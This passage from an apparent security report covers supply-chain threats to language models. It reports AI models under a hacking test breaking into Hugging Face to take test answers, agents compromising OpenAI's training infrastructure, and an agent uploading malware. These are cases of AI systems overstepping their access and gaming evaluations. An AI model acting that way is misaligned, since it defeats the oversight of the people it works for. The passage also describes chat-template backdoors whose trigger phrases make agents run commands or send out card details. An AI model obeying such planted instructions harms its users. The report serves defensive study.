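The programs that read model files have had flaws too. In 2024, the trade publication SC Media reported a critical flaw in llama-cpp-python, a widely used library for running GGUF models, that could let an attacker run code on the machine. In most of these cases, the attacker still has to persuade someone to open a malicious file. HiddenLayer found an exception in ChromaDB, a database for AI applications. Its server could load a model named in a request before checking whether the sender had permission, so an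 outsider could make it load a malicious model and gain full control of the server program.

### Hosting

A company that avoids public hubs and uploads its own model to a cloud platform still depends on that platform to store and load the right file. In April 2024, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz showed that a malicious model on Hugging Face's shared hosting could be used to attack other customers. According to SC Media, the attack could have compromised those customers' models. Wiz worked with Hugging Face to fix the vulnerability.

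The clearest test of replacing someone else's model came two years later. *Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026), also from Unit 42, describes a flaw in the software that developers use to upload models to Vertex AI. The software first copied each model to a temporary storage folder named using the customer's project ID and region. It checked whether a folder with that name existed, but not who owned it.

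An outsider could therefore create the folder first and receive the customer's model. They needed only a Google Cloud account and the victim's project ID, which is often public. In Hadad's test, a program detected the upload after 0.8 seconds and had replaced the file by 1.4 seconds. Google's system read the replacement about a second later. The customer saw nothing unusual, and the malicious file ran code when the customer deployed the model.

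Hadad's attack worked only if the customer hadn't specified a storage folder and the default folder for that region didn't exist yet. It therefore mainly threatened new projects and companies expanding into new regions.

It would also have been harder to use for a careful edit to a language model. The test file was only 601 bytes, whereas a language model's files usually take up many gigabytes. The attacker could have prepared an edited copy in advance if the victim was uploading a well-known open-weight model, but with a privately fine-tuned model they would have had a couple of seconds to edit weights they had never seen. Even a failed attempt would have left the attacker with a copy of the private model, which they could study before trying again elsewhere.

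Google fixed the flaw in two stages, on March 31 and April 15, 2026, after Unit 42 reported it on March 5. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Unit 42 had seen no real attacks that used it. Customers are fully protected only after they update the upload software to version 1.148.0 or later.

Vertex AI's tool for tracking experiments had a similar flaw, described in the Vulners vulnerability database entry *Bucket Squatting in Vertex AI Experiments leads to RCE and Model Theft*. It also involved predictable storage names and let outsiders steal or poison models. Google fixed this flaw in version 1.133.0, but the two later versions that Hadad tested still had the upload flaw.

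Hadad used a language model to help search the code and found that it greatly shortened work that used to take days. Attackers can do the same, so the number of known flaws may rise even if cloud platforms don't become less secure. Defenders can also find and fix flaws faster this way, as Google did here within six weeks of the report.

### How the routes compare

The routes differ most in whether the user has to make a bad choice. An attacker who relies on a look-alike name, an unfamiliar quantized copy or a malicious pickle file leaves the original model intact and has to persuade people to use something else. Users can receive the attacker's model without changing their habits if the attacker steals a token, reclaims a name or hijacks an upload.

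| Route | What an outsider needed | What users would have received | What happened to the opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked token (Lanyado; Ayrey) | A working token from a public page | An altered version of the original, under its real name | Many owners revoked theirs, but others still worked in 2026 |
| Look-alike name (Huynh and Hardouin) | A free account | A separate altered copy | Hugging Face disabled the copy |
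| Abandoned name (Saraf and Balassiano) | A free account and an unclaimed name | A different model at the old address | Google blocks such models, but the wider problem remained in 2025 |
| Conversion service (HiddenLayer) | A malicious file and some programming skill | An altered original, if its owner accepted the change | HiddenLayer reported no fix |
| Malicious pickle file (Trail of Bits) | A victim who loads the file | A model altered in memory | Safetensors avoids it, but pickle files remain in use |
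| Hijacked upload (Hadad) | A cloud account, a project ID and good timing | A replacement for the company's own model | Google fixed it in April 2026 |

Leaked tokens offer the widest reach for the least skill, since finding them takes little more than a thorough search. But an attacker can't choose who leaks a token or which names are abandoned, so both routes suit someone willing to alter any popular model, such as a criminal who wants as many victims as possible. A state that wanted to alter one particular company's model would have found Hadad's route more useful, because it could have chosen its victim by project ID.

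Nobody in these tests altered the weights of a language model that other people were already using. PoisonGPT was a separate, edited copy of a language model on a public hub. Lasso could have altered an original model but only created a new repository. The cloud tests replaced models with files that ran code. An attacker would have to combine this kind of access with one of the weight edits described earlier. There is no obvious technical obstacle, since the attacker can prepare the edit before gaining access, but these tests don't measure how often the whole attack would succeed.

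Users can easily protect themselves against attacks through some of these routes. Saraf and Balassiano recommend that developers request a specific version of a model by its unique identifier, rather than the newest one, and that companies keep their own copy of any model they rely on. If an attacker later uploads a new version with a stolen token, the developer's program will still fetch the old one. If the attacker has taken over an abandoned name, the requested version won't exist and the download should fail. Neither precaution helps if the chosen version was malicious from the start, which is the main danger with a stranger's quantized copy.

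## Scans of public model hubs for malicious models

A search of every public model on Hugging Face in November 2026 found malicious files among GGUF copies uploaded by strangers. The harmful content was in text and programs stored alongside the weights, not in the weights. Other malicious repositories that security researchers reported in 2026 worked in similar ways. None of these reports describes a language model whose parameters someone had secretly edited to harm its users, but the scanners could not have recognised such an edit.

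### Five malicious repositories in 3.27 million

*GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that a search of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on November 26 found five malicious ones, from two accounts. The five had 2,428 downloads by the next day and 2,807 a day later, according to *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026). The "victims" in Düzgün's title are downloads counted by Hugging Face, not people, and nobody knows how many computers the files infected.

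Both attackers used the chat template, a short script that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. The program that runs the model applies this script before every reply. The script normally marks who said what, but it can also add instructions that the user never sees.

An account called timdedid published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model, aimed at people who work in security. If the user's message contained "What is", the template added a fake system instruction telling any agent with access to a Windows command line to download and run a script. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

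The other account, Mir2k, hid a Windows program at the end of two model files. A GGUF file begins with a list of where each block of weights is, and programs such as llama.cpp read only those blocks, so they ignored the extra data and the model ran normally. The template contained an instruction to begin every answer with a command. If a user ran the command, it extracted the hidden program from the model file and started it. The program's functions included stealing browser passwords, recording keystrokes and mining cryptocurrency when the computer was idle, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026).

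Mir2k uploaded the files on November 22 and 24 with harmless templates and added the instruction on November 26, so anyone who checked the templates before then would have found nothing wrong. The account also created 12 empty repositories named after models that people were expecting, such as Qwen4-27B.

The attack did not use the weights in any of the five cases. Düzgün's free tool removes the hidden program and the malicious template and leaves the weights unchanged. At least one Mir2k model probably did have edited weights, but the edit was its advertised feature. Its name included "abliterated", a label for models whose refusals someone has removed.

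These attackers drew users faster than the PoisonGPT researchers did. The more popular Mir2k model had 1,488 downloads within five days, whereas most models on the hub never reach 200. All five repositories offered uncensored models, which the original developers rarely publish, so people who want one are used to downloading from strangers.

KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), a German check of the findings, confirmed that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by November 29. KIberblick found a copy of a timdedid model still on Ollama, another site for downloading models, and identified it by its hash. It also notes that Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files under 2 gigabytes. At 4 bits per weight, a single-file model with more than about 4 billion parameters is over that limit.

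### A backdoor that leaves the weights alone

Attackers can achieve much of the effect of a weight edit by changing a model's chat template instead. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 18 open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The attack added fewer than ten lines to each template and changed no weights. When a question contained the phrase "please answer precisely", the added lines inserted an instruction to give a plausible but wrong answer.

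With the trigger, average accuracy on simple factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. When asked what Nikola Tesla's father had wanted him to become, the unmodified model correctly answered a priest. The attacked model answered a doctor, an error few readers would notice.

Results with agents were more mixed. In a standard set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, the triggered template got GPT-OSS-20B to carry out the attacker's goal 69% of the time and Qwen3-8B 19% of the time. Qwen3-8B often concentrated on the user's task or reached its length limit while reasoning. In a separate demonstration, a web-browsing agent reached the checkout page of a mock shop in four trials. Each time, it sent the customer's full card details to the researchers and then completed the purchase as usual.

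Unlike the weight edits described earlier, a template backdoor has no side effects for a test to detect. When the input contains no trigger, the altered template passes the model exactly the same text as the original would, whereas even careful weight edits slightly change how a model responds to other inputs.

An attacker who alters a model's template risks being caught because people can read it. Fogel and colleagues recommend comparing the template line by line with the one the developer published, but they acknowledge that many companies customise their templates for legitimate reasons, so a difference doesn't prove an attack. An operator can also avoid a malicious template by using one they have already reviewed instead of the one in the file. Replacing the template would not undo changes to the model's weights.

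Few people seem to be checking models in practice. Fogel and colleagues uploaded several poisoned models to Hugging Face and show one that passed the site's security scans without a warning. They told Hugging Face and the makers of LM Studio, a program for running models, but neither had committed to a fix when the paper came out. The template attacks that Düzgün found followed the same pattern but used real malware.

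### Fake models that carry code

Many of the other malicious repositories found in 2026 didn't need a working model at all.

In May, a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter copied the page of a real OpenAI model almost word for word. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that the fake page included instructions to run a loader script, which fetched a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets from Windows computers. The script fetched its command from a separate website, so the attacker could change the malware without changing the repository.

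The fake reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked it, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns and looked automatically generated. An attacker can therefore fake the popularity that users often treat as a sign of safety, and the download count is a poor measure of how many people the malware reached.

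A campaign that began in September targeted people who run models on GPU servers. The company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories from seven accounts, most of them posing as small Qwen2 test models. The repositories had more than 32,000 downloads, according to *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on the findings. The most popular, with 28,412 downloads, contained no model. If the user allowed the repository's code to run, the code installed a cryptocurrency miner, and some versions also gave the attacker remote access.

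Hugging Face's automatic scanners didn't flag that repository, because they looked for known malware and dangerous file formats rather than harmful behaviour in ordinary Python code. After Hugging Face removed the first accounts, 19 more repositories appeared within days. Pluto Security estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000.

In November, the security company JFrog found malware on Hugging Face that an AI agent had apparently built and uploaded. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's report. A new account published a fake Llama model whose code collected passwords and access keys from any server that loaded it. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the code on its own machine and published its own keys. Five hours later, the same account uploaded a fake Mistral model with no weights,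 and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

| Find | What the repository seemed to offer | Where the harm was | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| May (HiddenLayer) | OpenAI's Privacy Filter | A loader script | About 244,000, almost certainly inflated |
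| September and October (Antipov) | Small Qwen2 test models | Python code | More than 32,000 |
| November (ThreatRoundup, on JFrog's find) | Llama and Mistral models | Python code and pickle files | No known victim |
| November (Düzgün) | Uncensored models | Chat templates and an added program | 2,428 by November 27 |

Smaller finds fit the same pattern. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository from March that held only a 10-kilobyte pickle file, which gave an attacker remote control of the machine that loaded it. The repository had 108 downloads in three days. An older JFrog scan flagged around 100 models for carrying dangerous code, but *Some Models Pose Security Risk* notes that other security researchers may have uploaded some of them. Some attackers use the hub without pretending to offer a model. The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging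 Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware Lures* (2026) counted 3,501 Hugging Face web apps that advertised fake cheats for computer games.

### How a bad file spreads

A harmful file can reach people who never visit its page, because developers build other models and programs on top of it. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) traced this reuse for 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged by January 2026. The count is more than 3,000 times Düzgün's five, mainly because the database flags files that could run code unsafely, whether or not anyone intended harm. The flagged model that developers used most often was one of Hugging Face's own test files.

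Nguyen and colleagues found references to 3,757 of the flagged models in 5,040 public code repositories. Developers had built 419 other models from 136 of the flagged models, and those 419 had nearly 23,000 downloads in total. On Hugging Face, 1,239 web apps referred to at least one flagged model. These figures come from searching code and metadata, so they show where a problem could spread rather than how many machines loaded a malicious file.

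One flagged model, which judges whether a text is positive or negative, had more than 655,000 downloads. It appeared in 449 code repositories and 82 web apps, and other people had fine-tuned it into 24 new models. Only four of those used the safetensors format, and most of the others kept the older format that had led the scanners to flag the original.

Edited weights would probably spread in the same way, and switching formats wouldn't remove them. A developer who fine-tunes a model starts from its existing weights, including any that an attacker has changed. In the experiments described earlier, a backdoor often still worked after one round of clean training. The fine-tuned model would also appear under a different name, perhaps that of a developer users trust.

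Nguyen and colleagues looked for recurring patterns in how 817 projects loaded flagged models, and none of the patterns included a check of the file's hash or origin. Some projects may check elsewhere, but the usual practice seems to be to pass a model's name to a download function and use the returned file without checking it.

### What the rate measures

Five malicious repositories among 3,273,389 is about 1.5 per million. The rate is about 22 per million if one counts only the 226,310 repositories with GGUF files, which included all five. Three of the five held the same file. The scan covered a single day, two days after Hugging Face had disabled the 13 repositories that JFrog found.

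None of these figures is a rate of weight tampering, because the scan could not have detected it. The number of edited models that a scan finds depends on two things:

expected finds = edited models on the hub × chance that the scan recognises one

A scan that has almost no chance of detecting a weight edit will find almost no edited models, however many exist. Düzgün would almost certainly still have reported five malicious repositories even if 3,000 of the models on Hugging Face had contained a hidden weight edit.

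Scanners look for things that shouldn't be in a model file, which, depending on the tool, include instructions that run a program, suspicious text in a template, or data after the last block of weights. These checks don't catch an edited weight, because it is a number like any other and no list exists of the values each weight should have. Hashes can verify only exact copies, not the many models that people have openly modified or converted.

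A scanner's report of a "backdoor" may refer to a change in the model's structure rather than its weights. In the database that Nguyen and colleagues used, a backdoor is a hidden structural change, such as an added operation that responds to a trigger. They examined the threats linked to 289 flagged models in detail and found no backdoors of this kind. The result doesn't cover backdoors made by changing the values of weights, which would leave the structure unchanged. Other methods examine a model's weights or behaviour, but these scans of the hub did not use them.

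### Confirmed cases of malicious weight edits

None of the 2026 finds above is a confirmed case of someone secretly editing a language model to harm its users. The closest case is PoisonGPT, a model with a planted falsehood that Huynh and Hardouin uploaded to the public hub as a demonstration. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, the company said it had seen no evidence of tampering with public models, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

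Openly altered models, by contrast, are common. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) counted more than 6,500 models in July that were labelled as having had their safety limits removed. Many hobbyists evidently know how to change a model's behaviour and publish it. A shortage of skill is therefore a poor explanation for the absence of confirmed attacks, although planting a hidden trigger is harder than removing refusals.

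Malicious edits may be rare because criminals can make money more easily with ordinary malware. They can also reuse code that already works elsewhere. The Pluto campaign earned only about 16 cents per download, but its most popular repository didn't contain a model. A criminal with an edited model would have to wait for the right people to use it and then find a way to profit from its answers.

The timdedid attack is the best evidence for this explanation. The attacker wanted an agent to run a command after a trigger phrase. Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft achieved this by rewriting a few neurons, but the attacker used a few lines of text in a template. Mir2k made the same choice, although both accounts published their own model files and could have changed any weight in them.

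The other possibility is that people have edited models maliciously and nobody has noticed. Security companies' tools scan for malicious code and templates, so attacks that use them are bound to dominate the companies' reports. Even those attacks often got past the hub's scanners. The victims of an edited model might not notice either. Someone whose computer is secretly mining cryptocurrency may notice it slowing down, but someone who gets a slanted answer or insecure code will probably assume the model made an ordinary mistake.

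How convincing this is depends on what the edit does. If an edited model made many agents send out passwords, some of their owners would eventually find the strange commands in their logs and trace them to the model. Such a campaign could stay hidden for a while, but it would get harder to hide as it grew. An edit that weakened the code written for one company, or changed a model's answers on one political subject, could stay hidden much longer because it would leave no stolen account or unknown program to investigate.

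Rarity therefore better explains the lack of confirmed attacks by ordinary criminals, who have easier methods and whose victims tend to notice. The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that no state or insider has tried to make a quiet, lasting change.

Hubs can scan templates much more easily than weights, and Fogel and colleagues describe simple rules that would have caught their own test files. If hubs adopt such rules, criminals who want to control other people's agents will have more reason to edit the weights instead.

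## Investigated break-ins and sabotage where models are stored or trained

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face and gained permission to change some of its source code. This is the closest any known intruder has come to being able to alter many public models at once, though Hugging Face found no sign that any model had changed. Insiders have also committed sabotage, but in the known cases they disrupted training or altered instructions rather than editing the weights of a released model.

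### What the intruders reached at Hugging Face

OpenAI had weakened the models' usual refusals for a test of hacking ability, and during the test they broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. Hugging Face gives a detailed account in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the forum user skybrian quotes the company's statement that no human directed the individual steps.

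The models got in through the site's dataset-processing system, then used credentials they found there to reach other machines. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* dates their arrival to July 11. Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13, after about two and a half days.

By then they had extensive access to the company's systems. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by the technology firm noze, reports that one stolen credential gave them administrator rights over several internal server clusters, because someone had mistakenly given a shared account too many permissions. They also obtained a file of 136 secret keys, although the company's controls blocked 84 other operations against its stores of credentials and keys. They could read a small set of source-code repositories, and another compromised account gave them permission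 to change code. They used that permission to propose a change to probe the system that builds and tests the company's software.

OpenAI (2026) called the result a "platform-level compromise", in which its models took test solutions directly from Hugging Face's production database.

| Part of Hugging Face | Access the models obtained | Changes the company found |
|---|---|---|
| Internal servers | Administrator rights on several clusters | The models ran their own programs on 11 machines |
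| Source code | Read and write | No unauthorised changes |
| Published software packages | A possible route through the source code | None, since the files match their expected hashes |
| Internal dataset database | Read | No writes |
| Public models | Not among the customer content listed as accessed | No evidence of tampering |

### "No evidence of tampering" and "could not have tampered"

Hugging Face's finding is better supported for its software than for its models, because the company compared the published packages with their expected hashes. For the models, noze reports the company's conclusion but doesn't describe a similar comparison across the hub's millions of repositories.

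Hugging Face had unusually good evidence of what the intruders had done. It recovered some of the intruders' logs from an outside server they had used as a base, and reconstructed about 17,600 actions. A state's hackers would try to keep such logs out of the victim's reach. Even with the logs, a simple search found only a quarter as many stolen secrets as a later one that decoded the intruders' messages. Hugging Face had brought in outside specialists to help, but no independent forensic report had confirmed the company's account when noze published its summary.

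It is less clear whether the models could have altered a public checkpoint. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* warns that the absence of an unauthorised software release doesn't mean the intruders lacked write access. But it describes write access only to source code, and neither it nor noze lists model file storage among the places the intruders could change.

An intruder at Hugging Face may still have had an indirect route, because someone who can change the programs that store, convert or deliver model files can change what users receive. HiddenLayer's test of the conversion service, described earlier, showed how one compromised program could have affected many publishers' models. The intruder would first have had to get altered code past any review and into service.

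That no model changed is weak evidence that the hub's defences would have prevented it. These intruders were looking for test answers, and altering a model would not have helped them. An intruder trying to plant a backdoor would have used the same access differently. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's account, as saying that whenever the intruding models issued a destructive cloud command, they used a setting that only simulates the result.

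### What a tamperer would still have needed

The edit would have been the easy part, because an attacker can prepare it in advance on a downloaded copy. They would have needed access to the hub only long enough to replace the file, and two and a half days would have been more than enough.

If the intruder uploaded the altered model in the ordinary way, the change would appear in the model's public history on the hub. If they instead replaced the stored file without adding a revision, the new file would not match the recorded hash, so they would have to change the hash too or rely on nobody checking it. Anyone who had downloaded the model earlier could also compare the two copies, though few would have a reason to.

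The altered file would also have had to survive the clean-up. Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised servers and replaced the stolen credentials, which locks an intruder out but doesn't repair a model file they already changed. To find such a file, the company would have to compare its stored models with a list of hashes that the intruder couldn't have edited. A program could do this for 3 million models if such a list exists.

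Faster detection would have left less time for all of this. Hugging Face's security tools raised alerts during the break-in, but noze reports that the alerts never gave a clear picture of it while it was under way. Much of the break-in happened over a weekend. The company has since changed its system so that serious alerts reach a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week.

One intrusion can't show how often others will happen, especially since this one began with very capable models, weakened safeguards and a test that rewarded hacking. But the weaknesses it exploited in Hugging Face's systems weren't rare. In the passages that skybrian quotes, the company says a capable human could have found and used the same flaws. Intruders had also reached credentials there before. Secure Blink's *Hugging Face Confirms AI-Driven Breach of Cloud Credentials* mentions a 2024 breach of Spaces,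 the hub's service for hosting web apps.

### The ByteDance intern

An insider can sabotage a model without breaking in. The best-known case of sabotage during training became public in October 2024, when ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for interfering with a model. Much more dramatic accounts of the incident were already circulating online.

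| | What ByteDance confirmed | What rumours added |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The intern "maliciously interfered" with training tasks in a research project | The intern used malware connected with Hugging Face to add broken code to the model |
| Motive | None given | Anger over how the team shared out its resources |
| Damage | No effect on commercial projects, online services or large language models | More than 8,000 GPUs affected and losses of millions of dollars |
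| Consequences | Dismissal in August, and reports to the intern's university and to industry associations | |

The figure of 8,000 GPUs comes from online posts that ByteDance called exaggerated, according to TechNode's *Doctoral intern dismissed for disrupting ByteDance AI training* (2024). Yicai Global's *[Fact Check] TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training* gives the rumoured loss as tens of millions, notes that the company didn't publish its own figure, and reports the rumoured method and motive. Yicai Global reports as confirmed that the intern used malicious code, but the part of the statement that Futurism quotes doesn't describe how the interference worked.

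ByteDance had an interest in playing down the damage, so its denials don't establish how much there was. It had less reason to invent the sabotage. Chen reports in the *South China Morning Post* that the intern worked in the team that develops the company's advertising technology.

The case is good evidence that a junior member of staff can get enough access to disrupt training, but much weaker evidence that they could plant a backdoor. Disrupting training is closer to making a model collapse with a bit flip than to planting a backdoor. It takes little precision, and colleagues are likely to notice because their experiments stop working. A backdoor would have to survive the rest of training, leave test results almost unchanged, and then reach a product.

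### Insiders who changed a model's instructions

Two later cases involved Grok, a chatbot already in public use, made by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. In February 2025, xAI blamed an employee for an instruction that told Grok to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation and had got around the company's review process.

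Neither case involved the weights. As with the malicious chat templates on Hugging Face, whoever made the change could get the behaviour they wanted by writing a sentence. Both changes were easy to spot. Users found the February instruction by asking Grok about it, and in May they saw the strange replies.

These cases are still relevant to weight tampering because they show that one person inside a developer could change what a deployed model told the public without proper approval. A developer may guard its weights more strictly than its instructions, since staff revise instructions often and have little reason to change finished weights. But if an insider did deploy an edited checkpoint, users would find no suspicious sentence in the instructions.

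AI agents that work inside a developer's systems can create a similar risk. On July 20, 2026, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Some training later resumed under tighter security, but reinforcement learning (training by reward) for its latest models intended for deployment stayed paused for two weeks. The article doesn't report any altered weights, but the compromised infrastructure is close to where new weights are produced. A developer also can't screen an agent's background or loyalties as it would an employee's.

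### Who can reach a closed model's weights

The people best placed to alter a closed model work for its developer or a company that hosts it. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes an early OpenAI statement that named Microsoft, its technology partner, alongside OpenAI and said outsiders could use its most capable models only over a network. Even that arrangement involves staff at two companies, and each further host adds administrators and machines.

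The research organisation RAND produced the most detailed public study of who could get to such weights. RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to attack a developer's weights, from stealing passwords to bribery, extortion and getting an agent hired. It then set out five levels of security, each including the measures of the levels below it.

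| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Access limits and a log of who opened the weights |
| 2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights kept only on servers, and logs that nobody can edit |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Central storage, approval by more than one person, and an insider-threat programme |
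| 4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage and hardware limits on outgoing data |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network and supervision of everyone who enters |

The plan does not address insiders until level 3. A developer at level 2 may let its whole development team use the weights and may have untracked copies on its network. RAND calls insiders one of the biggest risks at that level.

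The experts generally agreed that insiders are a serious threat but disagreed about what to do. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless far fewer people have access, perhaps in the low tens. Others thought such a large cut was unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. RAND's compromise is to let more people use the weights through restricted software that prevents them from copying the files.

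It isn't clear which level each developer has reached. In 2024, RAND considered level 5 not yet achievable. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the five levels to protect research knowledge. Its measures for the lower levels match industry practice that, according to RAND, most leading developers "might already be implementing".

In May 2025, Anthropic announced stricter protections for its most capable models, including a requirement that two people approve access to weights and limits on how fast data can leave its systems. The company aimed these protections mainly at theft by non-state attackers and did not promise that they would stop the most sophisticated insiders.

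Public records are a poor guide to how often states get past such defences. Many of the national-security experts told RAND that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. This is hard to check, but it is a good reason not to treat the short list of known cases as complete. RAND also warns that it mostly assumed the attacker was a foreign state working in secret. A developer would find it much harder to protect its weights from its own government, if that government was willing to use its legal or physical power.

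### Why protection against theft is not enough

Nearly all of this work is about theft. RAND's 2024 study deals only with stealing, copying or imitating weights, and explicitly excludes protecting them from alteration. The 2026 study is about unauthorised disclosure. Protections against theft and tampering overlap only partly, because a thief needs to read the weights and a tamperer needs to change them.

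The biggest difference between stealing a model and altering one is how much data the attacker has to move. If a developer limited outgoing data to one megabyte per second, a thief would need about 16 days to copy a model as large as the 4-bit version of Kimi K3.1 Pro. But the rank-one edit to GPT-J fits into about 41 kilobytes. An attacker could send in an edit like that in a fraction of a second, and a limit on outgoing data would not apply to it.

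Each extra copy of a model gives a thief another place to steal from, but a tamperer has to change a copy that will be deployed. Altering a forgotten copy on a researcher's server may achieve nothing. A separate copy that few people can write to helps the defender, who can compare it with the deployed one.

| Measure | Against theft | Against alteration |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | Slow down the copying of a large model | Little help |
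| Fewer copies | Fewer places to steal from | Fewer places to alter, but defenders need at least one trusted copy |
| Encryption in storage | A thief without the key can't read the file | Someone with the key can save a changed file |
| Approval by two people | Stops an insider acting alone | Also works, if it covers changes and releases as well as viewing |
| Checking the hash when the model loads | No help | Detects any change to the approved file |

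RAND's level 3 includes frequent integrity checks, which compare a system's configuration with a trusted baseline. Such a check might find a malicious program on a server, but it would find edited weights only if the developer also included the checkpoint's hash in the baseline.

The same break-in can allow both theft and tampering. RAND cites a 2010 *Wired* report that hackers who had broken into Google and other companies could also have altered source code. An investigator who finds that an intruder has copied a model's weights should therefore check whether the intruder could also have altered them.

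Preventing alteration should in one respect be easier than preventing theft, because hundreds of researchers may need to use a finished model but hardly anyone needs to change its file. A developer can make the approved checkpoint read-only and require two people to replace it, without slowing everyday research much. RAND recommends confidential computing, in which a processor keeps data encrypted and isolated while it is in use, as protection against theft. It could also hinder an administrator who tries to alter weights in memory, but only if the system checks that it loaded the right weights.

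The plan in RAND's 2024 study excludes open-weight models on the grounds that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public. That reasoning applies to theft, but a hospital that runs a public model still needs to know that nobody has tampered with its copy.

RAND covers alteration in its catalogue entry on model manipulation. The listed routes include insiders with access to development or deployment systems, stolen credentials, poor isolation between systems, and tampering while a model is being packaged. The entry also lists the disruption of replacing and rechecking models among the consequences. It is a short overview and lacks the detailed security levels that RAND provides for theft.

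Training is the hardest stage to protect from tampering because the weights are supposed to change at every step, so there is no correct hash to compare them with. If an insider tampers with the weights during training and nobody notices, the developer may sign the altered model and release it as genuine. Later hash checks would not detect the tampering, because users would have received the same model the developer approved.

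The developer has to watch the people and programs that produce the weights. It can require a second person to review changes to the training code, and keep logs that the staff running the training can't edit. It can also save checkpoints and rerun a suspicious stretch of training from the last one it trusts. But large training runs rarely repeat exactly, so a small difference between the two results wouldn't prove sabotage.

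## What past software supply-chain attacks suggest about frequency

Nobody has confirmed a case of someone secretly editing a language model to harm its users, so the closest available evidence on frequency is the record of attacks on software packages, the ready-made code that developers download and build into their own programs. Packages reach users much as model checkpoints do, from a publisher's account through a public registry to other people's machines. On npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, attackers added malicious versions to existing packages in 33 known incidents between April 2023 and September 2026. These attacks also threaten models directly, because malicious code on a server that runs a model may be able to rewrite its weights.

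### Attacks that stayed hidden for weeks or months

The American company SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their networks. In early 2020, hackers whom the US government later identified as Russian intelligence planted a program on the server that builds Orion. Whenever the server built a new version, the hackers' program swapped one source file for an altered copy and put the original back afterwards. The developers' code therefore looked clean, and SolarWinds signed the finished product as usual.

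About 18,000 customers received the altered software, starting in March 2020. The hackers used it to break further into the networks of only about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies. The security company FireEye discovered the attack that December while investigating a break-in on its own network.

An attacker could exploit a model developer's release server in a similar way. If a hidden program replaced the checkpoint with an altered copy after the last test and before anyone computed the hash, the developer would sign the altered copy.

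The XZ Utils attacker got access by patiently earning trust rather than by breaking in. XZ Utils is a compression program included in most versions of Linux, and for years one volunteer did nearly all the work on it. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing useful improvements and eventually gained the right to publish new versions. In February 2024, Jia Tan published a version with a backdoor that let the holder of a particular cryptographic key run commands on affected machines. The backdoor did nothing for anyone without the key, much like a backdoor in a model that activates only when the input contains its trigger.

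Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the XZ Utils backdoor about five weeks after its release because remote logins to a test machine were taking half a second too long. By then it had reached test versions of several Linux systems, but few of the stable versions that most servers run. A similar slowdown would not reveal an edited model, because multiplying by a changed weight takes no longer than multiplying by the original.

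### Attacks on machine-learning packages

Developers use the PyTorch library to train and run models. In December 2022, its experimental "nightly" version relied on a package called torchtriton, which the PyTorch team kept on its own site. An outsider uploaded a different package with the same name to PyPI, the main registry for Python code, and the standard installer gave priority to the PyPI copy. As with abandoned names on Hugging Face, the attacker didn't have to break into anything. For five days, Linux users who installed the nightly version also installed a program that sent out their login keys and other files. The fake package was downloaded more than 2,300 times.

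Ultralytics publishes a popular package for recognising objects in images. In December 2024, attackers exploited a vulnerability in the project's automated release process on GitHub to add cryptocurrency-mining code to the package, according to *CHASE* (2026). The first malicious version was available for about 12 hours. The project then released clean versions, but Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, notes that the attackers used an old, unrevoked token to publish two more malicious ones.

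### Stolen tokens that lead to more tokens

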